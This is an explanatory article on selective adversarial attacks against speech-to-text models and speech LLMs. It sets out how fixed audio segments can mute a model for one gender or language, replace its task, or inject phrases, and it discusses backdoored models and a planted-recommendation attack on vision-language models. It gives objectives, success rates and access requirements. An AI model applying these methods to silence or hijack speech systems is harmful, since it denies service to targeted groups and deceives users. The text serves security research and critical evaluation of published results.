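# Selective adversarial attacks: triggers that act only on inputs with a chosen attribute

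## What a selective attack is and how its success is measured

In a selective adversarial attack, the attacker alters every input to a machine-learning model in order to change the output only for inputs with a chosen attribute. For example, an attacker might add the same short sound to the start of every recording sent to a speech-to-text system, so that the system transcribes men's recordings as usual but returns blank transcripts for women's. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) built attacks of this kind that depended on the speaker's gender or the language spoken. They attacked Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, two speech LLMs, which are language models joined to a speech encoder so that they can follow text instructions about audio.

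An attribute function f(x) equals 1 if the input x has the chosen attribute and 0 if it does not. The attack should affect inputs with f(x)=1, the target group, and leave those with f(x)=0, the non-target group, unaffected. The trigger is the part of the input that sets off the attack, here the short sound.

### Perturbations and backdoors

Selective attacks come out of two older lines of research. One concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small alteration, often too faint for a person to notice, that changes a model's output. The early attacks computed a new alteration for each input. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change, computed in advance, that alters a model's output on most inputs to which the attacker adds it. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats the use of a single shared vector as the only technical difference.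 This difference matters in practice because the attacker can finish all the computing beforehand and never needs to see the input under attack. The sound in the opening example is a closely related kind of attack called an adversarial segment, which is placed before the recording, whereas an image perturbation is added on top of the picture.

In all of these attacks, the attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a signal that exploits how the finished model already responds. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead interferes with training to give the model a hidden rule, so that it misbehaves when a trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.

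Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe the main practical difference between backdoor triggers and universal perturbations. An attacker can choose almost anything as a backdoor trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, because training creates the link between the trigger and the misbehaviour. The form of a universal perturbation depends on the model, so the attacker has to find it. They also report that backdoor triggers usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

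The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction, between attacks at the training stage and attacks at the deployment stage. Some backdoors do not require control of test data, although NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training and test data, since someone must teach the model the pattern and later present it. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models to misbehave whenever one particular person speaks. The person's ordinary voice is the trigger, and the attacker changes nothing after training. The phrase "applied to every input" does not quite fit this case, because the altered model processes every input but the attacker adds no signal to any of them.

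An attacker normally needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, to compute a trigger for a frozen model. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes the training data and settings. The attacker uses the weights to calculate gradients, which show how to change each number in the trigger to bring the output closer to the desired one, and builds the trigger through thousands of these small changes. An attacker without the weights can query the model repeatedly, or compute the trigger on a substitute model and hope it works on the target. Using a finished trigger doesn't require access to the weights, only a way to get the trigger into the input.

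### The objective

Most selective attacks on frozen models, and some on training, amount to variations on one optimisation problem. Write δ for the trigger and x⊕δ for the input with the trigger attached, whether by adding it to the pixels or by placing it before the recording. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \underset{x:\,f(x)=1}{\text{average}}\; L_{\text{attack}}(x\oplus\delta)\;+\;\alpha\cdot \underset{x:\,f(x)=0}{\text{average}}\; L_{\text{preserve}}(x\oplus\delta)$$

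within some limit on the size of δ. For images the limit is usually a maximum change per pixel; for a segment of sound, a maximum length is the natural equivalent.

The attack loss is small when the model gives the output the attacker wants, such as an empty transcript. The preservation loss is small when the model's output matches a reference, which can be either the model's own earlier prediction or the correct label. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) uses the earlier prediction, mistakes included, because it assumes that the attacker does not know the correct answer. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) uses the correct label. Preserving the earlier prediction is arguably stealthier, since someone used to the model's usual errors would go on seeing them.

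The weight α determines how much side effects count in the total loss. Suppose one candidate trigger has an attack loss of 0.2 and a preservation loss of 0.5, and another has 0.6 and 0.1. At α=0.5 the totals are 0.45 and 0.65, so the first trigger has the lower total. At α=2 they are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second does. Raising α therefore favours triggers that disturb fewer non-target inputs and usually succeed less often on the target group, until at a large enough α the best trigger is one that does nothing.

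Selectivity has to be part of the objective, so setting α to zero is not enough to confine an attack to one group. In image classification, *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) found that a perturbation computed only on the chosen classes also damages the others badly.

The formula averages the losses within each group because a sum would give more weight to the larger group. With 99 non-target inputs for every target input, for example, a summed preservation term would have 99 times as many entries as the attack term and could outweigh it. Metzen and colleagues use a closely related form in which the two groups are pixels within an image, with a weight ω on hiding the chosen objects and 1−ω on leaving the rest of the scene alone. If the groups are equal in size, ω corresponds to α=(1−ω)/ω, so ω=0.5 means α=1.

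The attacker needs to know f(x) for every example used in this computation, because f(x) determines which loss applies. The attacker doesn't need those labels when using the trigger. The same sound goes before every recording, and the outcomes differ because of how the model's response to the sound combines with its response to the voice.

*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate perturbation for each class of image to harden models. Benz, Zhang and colleagues point out that this set is no use as an attack, because an attacker who doesn't know an incoming image's class can't tell which perturbation to add. A selective trigger avoids this problem because the attacker can add the same trigger to every image. The labels used to compute the perturbation don't have to come from people either. Metzen and colleagues use the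 network's own predictions, and they need no labels for new images, where running the network first might take too long.

### What the attack can depend on

In the speech example, the condition is a property of the attacked input itself. Such properties include gender, language, the class of an image and the identity of a speaker.

The condition can also depend on a different input from the one the attacker alters. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, perturb a picture that a user later uploads to a vision-language model. The model discusses the picture normally, turn after turn, until the user asks about a chosen topic, such as which stock to buy, and then it gives the attacker's recommendation. Here f is a function of the question. The objective again has one term for the planted answer and an equally weighted term for a normal answer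 to an unrelated question. Each picture gets its own perturbation, so the perturbation is not universal in the usual sense. The attack is selective because the same altered picture is present for every question in the conversation but triggers the planted answer only when the question is about the chosen topic.

An attack can also require both an added trigger and a property of the input. In *BadFair*, Xue and colleagues tamper with the training data of text classifiers, including one that flags toxic comments. The resulting model treats comments about different religious groups alike until a trigger appears in the text, and then it misclassifies comments about one group while still handling the others correctly. Gao and colleagues call backdoors class-specific when the trigger and source class jointly determine the outcome. The speech example also combines a sound with a property, but there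 the sound is always present and only the speaker varies. Most inputs in *BadFair* carry no trigger, so the attacker must also consider these clean inputs, which the two-term objective leaves out. Xue and colleagues therefore set a separate goal of high accuracy on text without the trigger. An attack on a frozen model doesn't need this goal, because removing the sound restores the model's original behavior.

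### Two rates, and what they hide

The success rate of a selective attack is the share of target-group inputs on which it has its intended effect. The false-positive rate is the share of non-target inputs on which it also has that effect. Describing the attack requires both rates. Work on universal perturbations usually reports a single fooling ratio, which *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines as the percentage of samples whose prediction changes. If a test has equal numbers of men and women, an attack that changes the prediction for every woman and no man scores 50%, as does one that changes it for a random half of each group.

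Differences between the groups can also mislead. *CD-UAP* subtracts the accuracy lost on non-target classes from the accuracy lost on target classes. A gap of 60 points could mean a loss of 80 points on target classes and 20 on non-target classes, or losses of 62 and 2. Someone monitoring the model would notice the first attack far more easily.

In an invented example, an attacker tests a sound on 1,000 recordings from the target group and 1,000 from the non-target group. The sound produces blank transcripts for 900 target recordings and 20 non-target recordings, so the success rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 2%. Of the 920 blank transcripts, 900 (97.8%) belong to the target group, which makes the attack look very precise.

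That figure depends on the even split, however. If the target group is speakers of a rare language who account for 1% of traffic, then 100,000 recordings include 1,000 from the target group and 99,000 from other speakers. The same two rates now give 900 blank transcripts in the target group and 1,980 outside it, so fewer than a third of the affected recordings come from the target group.

| Target group's share of traffic | Affected in target group, per 100,000 recordings | Affected outside it | Target group's share of all affected |
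|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 97.8% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83.3% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

To get back to 97.8% at a 1% share, the attacker would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.02%. A test on 1,000 non-target recordings could hardly confirm a rate that low, because the expected number of failures would be only 0.2.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. In every row, a recording from the target group is 45 times as likely to come back blank as any other recording, and the harm to people in that group is the same no matter who else is affected. It matters more to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because in the last two rows most complaints would come from people the attack was supposed to spare.

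The false-positive rate also depends on which non-target inputs the tester picks, so a rate measured on one test set may not hold on another. In one experiment by Krčo and colleagues, a backdoored version of the speech LLM Qwen2.5-Omni 3B gave the attacker's output on 3.8% of clips from other speakers in one collection and 26.1% in another, though the rates varied widely between training runs.

### How fine the control is

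Ma and colleagues say that selectivity gives the attacker "fine-grained control over the model outputs". The attacker first decides whom the attack affects by choosing f. This choice is limited to attributes that leave some trace in the model's internal processing, because the attack relies on that trace.

Attacks vary more in how much control they give over the output. An attacker may accept any wrong answer or want a particular one, such as silence, a different task from the one the user requested, or a fixed recommendation. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a single perturbation could push different images towards different chosen classes. Backdoors allow more control. Krčo and colleagues trained models to negate what the targeted speaker said, so the false transcript depended on the content of the speech.

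A selective attack is also judged by how much everyone else notices, which α governs only in part. Metzen and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if the input looks nearly unchanged and the output looks mostly as a person would expect for that scene. An attack can have a false-positive rate of zero and still be conspicuous, because that rate counts only the intended effect. When Krčo and colleagues put their backdoor into the transcription model Whisper-medium, the attacker's phrase never appeared in the transcripts of one multilingual benchmark, FLEURS, so the false-positive rate there was zero. But the word error rate (inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%.

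## Silencing a speech model for every speaker

Ma and colleagues built their selective attack on a simpler one that silences a speech model no matter who is talking. In the two-part objective, f(x)=1 for every recording, so there is no non-target group and the preservation loss drops out. The simpler attack targets only the mechanism that ends a transcript.

### The end token

Speech-to-text models such as OpenAI's Whisper have an encoder, which turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder, which turns those vectors into text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the recording and the transcript so far. The vocabulary also includes special tokens that don't represent speech sounds, such as the end token, which stops the transcript as soon as the decoder selects it.

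Speech LLMs stop in the same way as Whisper, although their design differs. *Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) describes a common design in which a trained module converts a speech encoder's output into vectors that a text language model can process as part of its prompt. The user's written instruction forms the rest of the prompt, and the language model then produces its answer token by token. In Whisper, a few special tokens at the start of the decoder's input set the language and task, and there are no free-form instructions.

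For a recording of someone saying "good morning", the model normally outputs "good", then "morning", then the end token. If a sound placed before the speech makes the end token the most likely first token, the decoder stops immediately and the transcript is empty. The attacker only has to change one prediction, whereas producing a particular false sentence requires getting every token of it right.

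Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, turned this into an objective. Write y₁ for the first token of the output, q for the prompt or task setting, and x₁ to x_N for the recordings that the attacker uses to compute the segment δ. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P\big(y_1=\text{end}\;\big|\;\delta\oplus x_i,\;q\big)$$

within limits on the segment's length and loudness. A recording adds nothing to the sum when the end token is certain to come first, 0.69 when its probability is one half, and 4.6 when its probability is 1%. The search therefore concentrates on the recordings that still produce text.

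### Muting Whisper

Raina and colleagues used about five hours of audiobook recordings to compute a separate 0.64-second segment for each of eight Whisper models, which had between 39 million and 769 million parameters. They then tested each segment on 2,939 new audiobook recordings. The segments muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of the recordings, depending on the model, while a random sound of the same length had no effect. The segments were quieter than normal speech and probably sound like static to a listener. Raina and colleagues also confirmed that Whisper's built-in detector for recordings without speech never went off, so the blank transcripts did come from the end token.

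The few failures were mostly on long recordings. On the medium-sized multilingual model, the recordings that were not muted had transcripts that averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the rest. The segment still cut their transcripts to about 25 words, mainly by deleting text rather than changing it.

To see why some recordings were not muted, Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the first token's probability responded to small changes in the segment and in the speech. On the same model, when muting succeeded, the average sensitivity was 3,371 for the segment and 143 for the speech. When muting failed, it was 314 for the segment and 803 for the speech. Muting therefore tended to succeed when the segment influenced the first prediction more than the speech did, although these figures don't explain why one part had more influence.

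The segments also worked on other kinds of English speech, muting at least 92.4% of recordings from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and a collection of short clips. They did much worse when Raina and colleagues switched the models from transcribing English to translating other languages into English. They still muted at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages on the smallest model, but only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones on the medium model. Raina and colleagues describe the segment as an "acoustic realization" of the end token, meaning a sound that the model treats as that token. The drop suggests that larger models treat the segment this way mainly under the conditions in which the attacker computed it. Because the test changed both the language and the task, we can't tell which mattered.

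An attacker could use a muting sound to get harmful speech past automated moderation, and a speaker could use the same sound to stop an eavesdropper from automatically transcribing private conversations.

### Muting speech LLMs

Speech LLMs needed a longer sound. Ma and colleagues found that a 0.64-second segment muted almost no recordings on either Qwen2-Audio or Granite-Speech, though it raised the word error rate. A 3.2-second segment muted 99.9% of recordings on Qwen2-Audio with a decoding method called beam search. On Granite-Speech, the attack muted 98.5% of recordings with greedy decoding but only 46.0% with beam search.

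Greedy decoding takes the most likely next token at each step. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts and compares their overall scores, so a transcript that starts with a likely token can lose to one whose later tokens are more likely. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the length penalty, an adjustment to these scores that keeps beam search from favouring short outputs.

Suppose, for example, that the segment raises the end token's probability to 0.6 at the first step. Greedy decoding selects that token and returns an empty transcript. Suppose also that the best real transcript has 20 tokens, the first with a probability of 0.3 and each of the others with 0.95. Its total log probability is about −2.18, against −0.51 for the empty transcript, so a system that compared these totals would choose the empty one. If the system divides each total by the number of tokens, however,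 the real transcript scores −0.11 and the empty one still scores −0.51, so the system chooses the real one. The segment would then have to raise the end token's probability to about 0.9 to mute the model.

Beam search does not protect against a segment that makes the end token nearly certain. Raina and colleagues also ran Whisper with beam search, keeping five candidates, and still muted over 97% of recordings. The Granite-Speech segment may have made the end token the most likely choice on most recordings without making it nearly certain. A muting rate measured only with greedy decoding can therefore greatly overstate how well an attack would work on a system that uses beam search.

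Ma and colleagues also tested their segments on other speech collections, written instructions and languages, and the segments mostly kept working. They report a muting rate of over 97% with other instructions, but their detailed results include a rate of 85.2% for TED talks with a prompt about the speaker's gender. The rate on German speech was 74.0%. A fixed sound can evidently have a weaker effect on one language than another even when the attacker wants it to work on all of them, and an attacker who selects by language tries to widen that kind of gap.

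An attack with the opposite aim provides more evidence that the end token controls output length. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made speech LLMs continue until they reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, mostly by lowering the end token's score at each step. This worked on 87% of recordings for one model and 84% for another. When they removed the part of the objective that acts directly on the end token, success fell from 84% to 12%. The attack needs a new perturbation for each recording.

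### Replacing the task

A segment can also make a model perform a different task from the one its operator chose. Raina and Gales showed this on the medium-sized multilingual Whisper model, which can either transcribe speech in its original language or translate it into English. They first had the model translate a set of recordings normally, then searched for a segment that made those translations the most likely output when the model was set to transcribe. This is harder than muting because the segment has to influence the whole output instead of one token.

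They tried three segments on French speech, with increasingly loose limits on length and amplitude. The table gives the average probability that a language detector assigned to English, and the word error rate against a correct English translation.

| Whisper's setting | Segment | Amplitude limit | Probability of English | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | None | n/a | 0% | 115% |
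| Transcribe | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% | 91.5% |
| Transcribe | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% | 79.4% |
| Transcribe | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% | 57.6% |
| Translate | None | n/a | 100% | 55.3% |

The error rate in the first row exceeds 100% because the model produced French text, and a wrong transcript can contain more errors than the reference has words. With the strongest segment, the model translated almost as well as it did when its operator asked for a translation. But that segment is eight times as long as the one in *Muting Whisper* and its amplitude limit is a hundred times higher, so the near-complete success comes from an attack designed with little regard for staying unnoticed.

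The output for each recording was either almost entirely English or almost entirely French. A stronger segment switched more recordings rather than producing more mixed text, so the weakest segment's average of 42.9% means that it fully switched the task for about 43% of recordings.

On German, Russian and Korean speech, the strongest segment produced English at least 95% of the time, but the translations were worse than the model's normal ones, partly because they contained extra text. For Russian, 167 outputs began with the stray phrase "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. The decoder seems to have converted the segment itself into words before translating the speech.

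Ma and colleagues extended task control to speech LLMs, where the sound has to override a written instruction. The prompt, which the attacker does not change, asks for a translation into French, but when the segment is added before the recording, the model returns an English transcript. They measured the language of the output and its word error rate, since a text in English can still be a poor transcript. Raina and Gales point out that this kind of attack can only trigger tasks the model has already learned, so they left out the smaller Whisper models, which translate poorly. Speech LLMs can perform many more tasks than Whisper, so an attacker has more to choose from.

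### How much access the attacker needs

Ma and colleagues assumed white-box access to the whole model, but later work has shown that access to part of it can be enough. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) computed a universal perturbation for Qwen2-Audio using gradients from its speech encoder alone. They synthesised a recording of a chosen phrase, ran it through the encoder and saved the output vectors. They then searched for one faint sound that, when added to any recording, brought the encoder's output close to those vectors at every moment. The language model then responds as if someone had spoken the chosen phrase.

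Ziv and colleagues tested three phrases on three speech datasets. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's transcript matched the phrase. The average success rate was 92.6% for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for a threat to delete the user's data and 72.8% for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", where alternative spellings of the name were accepted. Random noise never worked. Skipping the language model also halved the memory needed and made each step of the search 3.7 times as fast.

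This matters because companies often combine a publicly available encoder with a private language model. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper. In principle, an attacker could compute a perturbation on the public encoder and use it against a closed product. Ziv and colleagues tested only one model, though, and retraining the encoder might weaken the attack.

*SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also found the encoder to be a weak point in models that answer questions about videos with sound. On one benchmark, a shared audio perturbation that pushed the encoder's output away from its normal value reversed 89% of the correct answers, while one that directly lowered the probability of the correct answer reversed only 10%. But the encoder attack reversed only 13% on a second benchmark, about musical performances, and the paper reports limited transfer between models.

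### Transfer to other models

An attacker with no access to the target model has to use a muting segment computed on another model, and these segments transfer badly. Raina and colleagues tried segments made for the smallest and the medium-sized Whisper models on other sizes, and the segments muted 0% of recordings. Segments computed on up to four models at once worked on at most two of them.

Raina and colleagues explain this by looking at the vectors a model stores for its tokens. Tokens that sound alike tend to have similar vectors, and ordinary words have similar neighbours across models. In four sizes of Whisper, "zoo" is close to "Z", "j" and "ch". The end token doesn't correspond to a real sound, so its position can differ between models, and a sound that matches it in one may not match it in another.

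Their measurements only partly support this explanation. Between the two smallest English-only models, the end token's position relative to ordinary words changed by 12.1, while the average change for ordinary words was 3.5. Between the smallest multilingual model and the one called "small", the end token's position changed by 4.6, less than the ordinary words' average of 5.5, but the segment still failed to transfer. It may be that a similar position allows a shared muting sound to exist but doesn't make a search on one model likely to find it.

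Attacks that only try to garble the transcript transfer somewhat better between models, but still to a limited extent. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen et al., 2026) describes an attack that generates a new perturbation for each recording as the person speaks. Perturbations aimed at one speech recogniser raised the word error rate of a closely related one from 2% to as much as 19%, but changed Whisper's by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use surrounding words to repair damaged sounds, and that its different input format also hinders the attack.

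In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) did affect commercial services without any access to them. They computed a universal perturbation using Whisper-small and tested it on speech recognition from Tencent, Alibaba and iFlytek. In 84%, 84% and 60% of recordings respectively, the number of character errors was at least half the length of the original transcript. However, the perturbation had about five times the power of the speech, while Xie and colleagues limited theirs to a hundredth of the speech's power. The *DUAP* perturbation also garbled the text instead of blanking it.

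In November 2026, *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* described transfer between audio models as a persistent challenge. An attacker who wants a short, quiet sound that reliably mutes a particular model still needs access to that model's weights.

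## Silencing a speech model for one gender or one language

Ma and colleagues turned their mute-all sound into a selective attack by changing the output they wanted for some of the recordings. For a recording x, the desired output y* is

$$y^*(x)=\begin{cases}\text{end token} & \text{if } f(x)=1\\ \hat{y}(x) & \text{if } f(x)=0\end{cases}$$

where ŷ(x) is the transcript that the model gives for x without any attack. To mute women, the attacker sets f(x)=1 for every recording of a woman and looks for the segment δ that makes all these desired outputs as likely as possible:

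$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{x}\log P\big(y^*(x)\;\big|\;\delta\oplus x,\;q\big)$$

For a woman's recording, the loss is the same as in the mute-all attack, and the segment only has to change the first token. For a man's recording, the transcript's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the segment has to leave twenty or so predictions in a row undisturbed. These goals conflict because a sound that makes the model output the end token first for one voice tends to do so for other voices too, as the mute-all results show.

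For recordings of men, the target is the model's own transcript, mistakes included, rather than a correct one written by a person. An experiment with the attack that makes the model transcribe speech instead of translating it supports this choice. Ma and colleagues computed two versions of that attack's segment, one using the model's own transcripts as the target and the other using human transcripts. They asked the model for the speaker's gender with each segment in place. Accuracy was 92.7% without a segment, 90.7% with the version based on the model's own transcripts, and 60.8% with the version based on human transcripts. With the last version, the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering. Matching the model's usual output seems to do less damage to its other abilities.

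For gender, Ma and colleagues used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings whose metadata lists each reader as male or female, in roughly equal numbers. They computed the segments on 2,864 recordings (5.1 hours) and tested them on 2,939 others (5.3 hours). For language, they used FLEURS, in which speakers of different languages read the same set of sentences. They computed the segments on seven to ten hours of recordings per language and tested them on 645 recordings in English, 676 in French and 945 in Mandarin Chinese.

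All the selective segments last 3.2 seconds and target Qwen2-Audio, which is instructed to transcribe the speech and uses beam search over five candidates. Each search for a segment took about a day on a single data-centre GPU. In the main results, the segments have no loudness limit.

### Women and men

The table gives the share of recordings that came back blank and the word error rate for each gender.

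| Segment | Men: blank | Men: WER | Women: blank | Women: WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Mute women | 14.7% | 19.4% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| Mute men | 71.2% | 73.2% | 0.3% | 6.6% |

The segment that mutes women has a success rate of 92.2% and a false-positive rate of 14.7%, compared with 71.2% and 0.3% for the segment that mutes men.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each submit one recording with the mute-women segment added to the start. The model returns a blank transcript for 922 of the women and 147 of the men. Women account for 86% of the 1,069 blanks, and a woman is about six times as likely as a man to get one. On a service where one speaker in ten is a woman, 10,000 such recordings would produce 922 blanks for women and 1,323 for men, so most complaints would come from men.

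With the mute-men segment, the same 2,000 people would get 712 blanks for men and 3 for women, so 99.6% of the blanks would be men's. That precision is a rough estimate because only four or five of the women's test recordings (0.3%) came out blank.

The mute-women segment also affected men, whose word error rate more than tripled, from 5.9% to 19.4%. Their deletions rose from 1.0 to 14.0 per hundred words, while insertions and substitutions barely changed. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that selective segments can suppress outputs for one group while "leaving others unaffected" is therefore too strong for this segment.

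A blank transcript counts as the deletion of every word in the recording, so most of these deletions come from the 14.7% of recordings that produced blank transcripts. The average length of the men's transcripts fell 13%, from 16.5 words to 14.4, which is about what the loss of those recordings would cause. If the blank transcripts account for most of the deletions, the men who still got a transcript had an error rate between 6% and 8%. About one man in seven would get no transcript, while the typical man would notice no change.

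The mute-men segment had a different side effect. It left almost no women's transcripts blank, but it raised the error rate on women's recordings by nearly half, from 4.5% to 6.6%. Blank transcripts can explain only about 0.3 percentage points of that increase. The rest comes from missing or changed words in transcripts that otherwise looked normal, which are harder for a user to spot than a blank transcript.

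The women's recordings that escaped the mute-women segment were longer than usual. Only 7.8% of women's recordings produced any text, and the average transcript length across all of them was 2.2 words, so the non-empty transcripts averaged about 28 words, compared with 19 without the attack. The attack on Whisper also failed mostly on long recordings. However, the men's recordings that escaped the mute-men segment produced transcripts of ordinary length.

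It isn't clear why the attack muted women so much more often than men. One possibility is that the mute-women segment has a higher success rate in exchange for more side effects, since it blanks more recordings overall (1,069 of 2,000 in the example, against 715). Computing each segment with several values of the weight α would show whether the mute-men attack could reach 92% with similar side effects, but Ma and colleagues report only one result for each direction.

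They also don't report how much the results vary across repeated searches, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Attacks of this general kind can vary a lot between runs. When Krčo and colleagues trained their voice-activated backdoor into Whisper-medium three times, the success rate averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points.

Each segment, a fixed burst of noise, sorts recordings by the speaker's gender nearly as well as Qwen2-Audio does when asked. If a blank transcript counts as a guess that the speaker belongs to the target group, and a non-blank one as a guess that the speaker doesn't, then with equal numbers of men and women the mute-women segment would be right about 89% of the time and the mute-men segment about 85%. The model scored 92.7% when Ma and colleagues asked it for the speaker's gender. That figure is not necessarily the upper limit, because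 the model's internal vectors may contain more information about gender than its answers show.

Ma and colleagues count 90 speakers in the test set, or about 45 men. The false positives, 14.7% of the men's recordings, might be scattered across many men or come almost entirely from six or seven whose voices the segment affects as it does women's. In the second case, a man whose first recording came back blank could expect the same for nearly every later one.

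### English, French and Chinese

For language, Ma and colleagues tested two pairs in both directions. Error rates for Chinese count characters instead of words.

| Segment | Target language: blank | Target language: error rate | Kept language: blank | Kept language: error rate, without and with the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mute English, keep French | 85.4% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 10.3% → 12.6% |
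| Mute French, keep English | 62.1% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 5.6% → 19.0% |
| Mute English, keep Chinese | 85.4% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
| Mute Chinese, keep English | 92.6% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% → 14.9% |

The false-positive rate is zero for three of the four segments, which looks cleaner than either gender attack. Ma and colleagues' description of the attack as working "without significantly affecting" the other language is fair when that language is French or Chinese, but English did much worse. The mute-French segment more than tripled the English error rate. The mute-Chinese segment left no English recording blank but raised the error rate from 5.6% to 14.9%, or about one error in every seven words. Most of the increase came from substitutions, which rose from 3.4 to 9.6 per hundred words, so an English speaker would still get a full-length transcript.

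Ma and colleagues argue that the attack works better on English and Mandarin than on English and French because the first two languages differ more, so the model can more easily tell them apart. The muting rates for French (62.1%) and Mandarin (92.6%) fit this explanation. But if language distance alone explained the results, English should also be easier to mute when the kept language is Mandarin, and the rate was 85.4% in both pairs. The 645 English recordings were enough to reveal a difference of thirty points, like that between French and Mandarin, though a difference of three or four points could go unnoticed.

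The side effects on the kept language give the explanation some further support. French suffered slightly more than Chinese, and English suffered more when paired with French (19.0%, with some blanks) than with Chinese (14.9%, with none). These differences are all in the predicted direction, but swapping the two languages in a pair had a larger effect. English lost 13.4 and 9.3 points when it was the kept language, while French and Chinese lost 2.3 and 0.4. The distance between two languages can't explain this gap, because it is the same in either direction.

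French may also just be harder to silence. The mute-all segment, which Ma and colleagues computed on English speech, muted 98.4% of Chinese recordings and 92.0% of French ones. This segment doesn't have to tell languages apart, so the six-point gap doesn't depend on linguistic distance, though it is much smaller than the thirty-point gap in the selective attack.

The blank rate also makes the mute-French attack look weaker than it is. The segment left very little usable French, with an overall error rate of 89.7%, close to the figures for the other targets. French and Chinese differ much less by error rate than by blank rate. If the blank French recordings were of average length, the 38% that still produced text had an error rate of roughly 70%, and their transcripts averaged about 18 words instead of 25.

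Two language pairs, both including English, are too few to separate the effect of distance between the languages from that of other differences, such as how much of each language was in the training data. A better test would use several pairs at different distances, including some without English, and compare each selective attack's muting rate with that of a non-selective attack on the same language.

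Such a test would also have to account for differences between speakers. FLEURS controls for subject matter by using the same sentences in every language, but the readers are different, and their microphones and rooms may be too. The effect of a segment computed on these recordings could therefore depend partly on the recording conditions. Recordings of bilingual people reading in both their languages would rule this out.

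### Quieter segments

People easily notice a loud burst of noise before every recording, so Ma and colleagues repeated the experiments with the segment's amplitude capped at 0.02, where 1 is the loudest value a recording can hold. They describe the resulting sound as effectively undetectable to listeners.

| Segment | Success rate: no limit | Success rate: limit of 0.02 | False-positive rate: no limit | False-positive rate: limit of 0.02 |
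|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mute women | 92.2% | 85.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Mute men | 71.2% | 68.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Mute English, keep French | 85.4% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mute French, keep English | 62.1% | 32.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Mute English, keep Chinese | 85.4% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mute Chinese, keep English | 92.6% | 63.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gender attacks lost only a few points, while the success rate for muting English fell by about three quarters. The mute-all segment still muted 98.3% of recordings at the same amplitude, down from 99.9%, so the limit itself can't be what prevents muting. Selecting by language needs a stronger signal than selecting by gender, at least with this search. A longer search or a longer segment might recover some of the loss.

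The quieter segments also did less harm to English when it was the language to be kept. Its error rate was 7.7% when French was muted, compared with 19.0% for the loud segment, and 7.1% when Chinese was muted, compared with 14.9%. The quieter segment for muting women did not lower the error rate for men, which was 20.1%.

Blank rates understate the effect here as well. With the quieter mute-Chinese segment, 63.7% of Chinese recordings came back blank, but the character error rate was 102.8% because many of the other transcripts were missing text or contained text that nobody had spoken. For French, the error rate was 58.4%, with 32.5% of recordings blank. An attacker could make a service useless for Chinese speakers at low volume, but could not use these segments to silence English speakers cleanly without being heard.

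The strong results for gender therefore hold when the segments are quiet enough that people might miss them, but the strong results for language mostly come from segments people could probably hear.

### Does the model's own estimate of gender decide who goes silent?

Ma and colleagues looked for the mechanism by comparing two measurements on each recording. They asked Qwen2-Audio for the speaker's gender without any attack and measured the probability it gave to "male". They also divided the length of the transcript under attack by the length of the correct transcript, so 0 means an empty transcript and 1 means a full-length one. They then plotted the cumulative average of this ratio against the probability of "male", so each point averages all the recordings up to a given probability.

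With the mute-women segment, transcripts grew longer as the probability of "male" rose, and the mute-men segment showed a similar trend. Ma and colleagues conclude that the attack depends heavily on how the model itself classifies the speaker's gender.

The plot shows less than that, because the curve is almost certain to rise if the attack works and the model usually gets gender right. Suppose the mute-women segment cut every woman's transcript to 12% of its normal length and every man's to 87%, roughly the averages in the experiment, no matter how male or female the model judged each voice to be. The recordings with the lowest probability of "male" would nearly all be women's, so the cumulative average would start near 12% and climb to about 50% as men's recordings were added. The curve would rise even though the model's estimate had no influence on any individual outcome.

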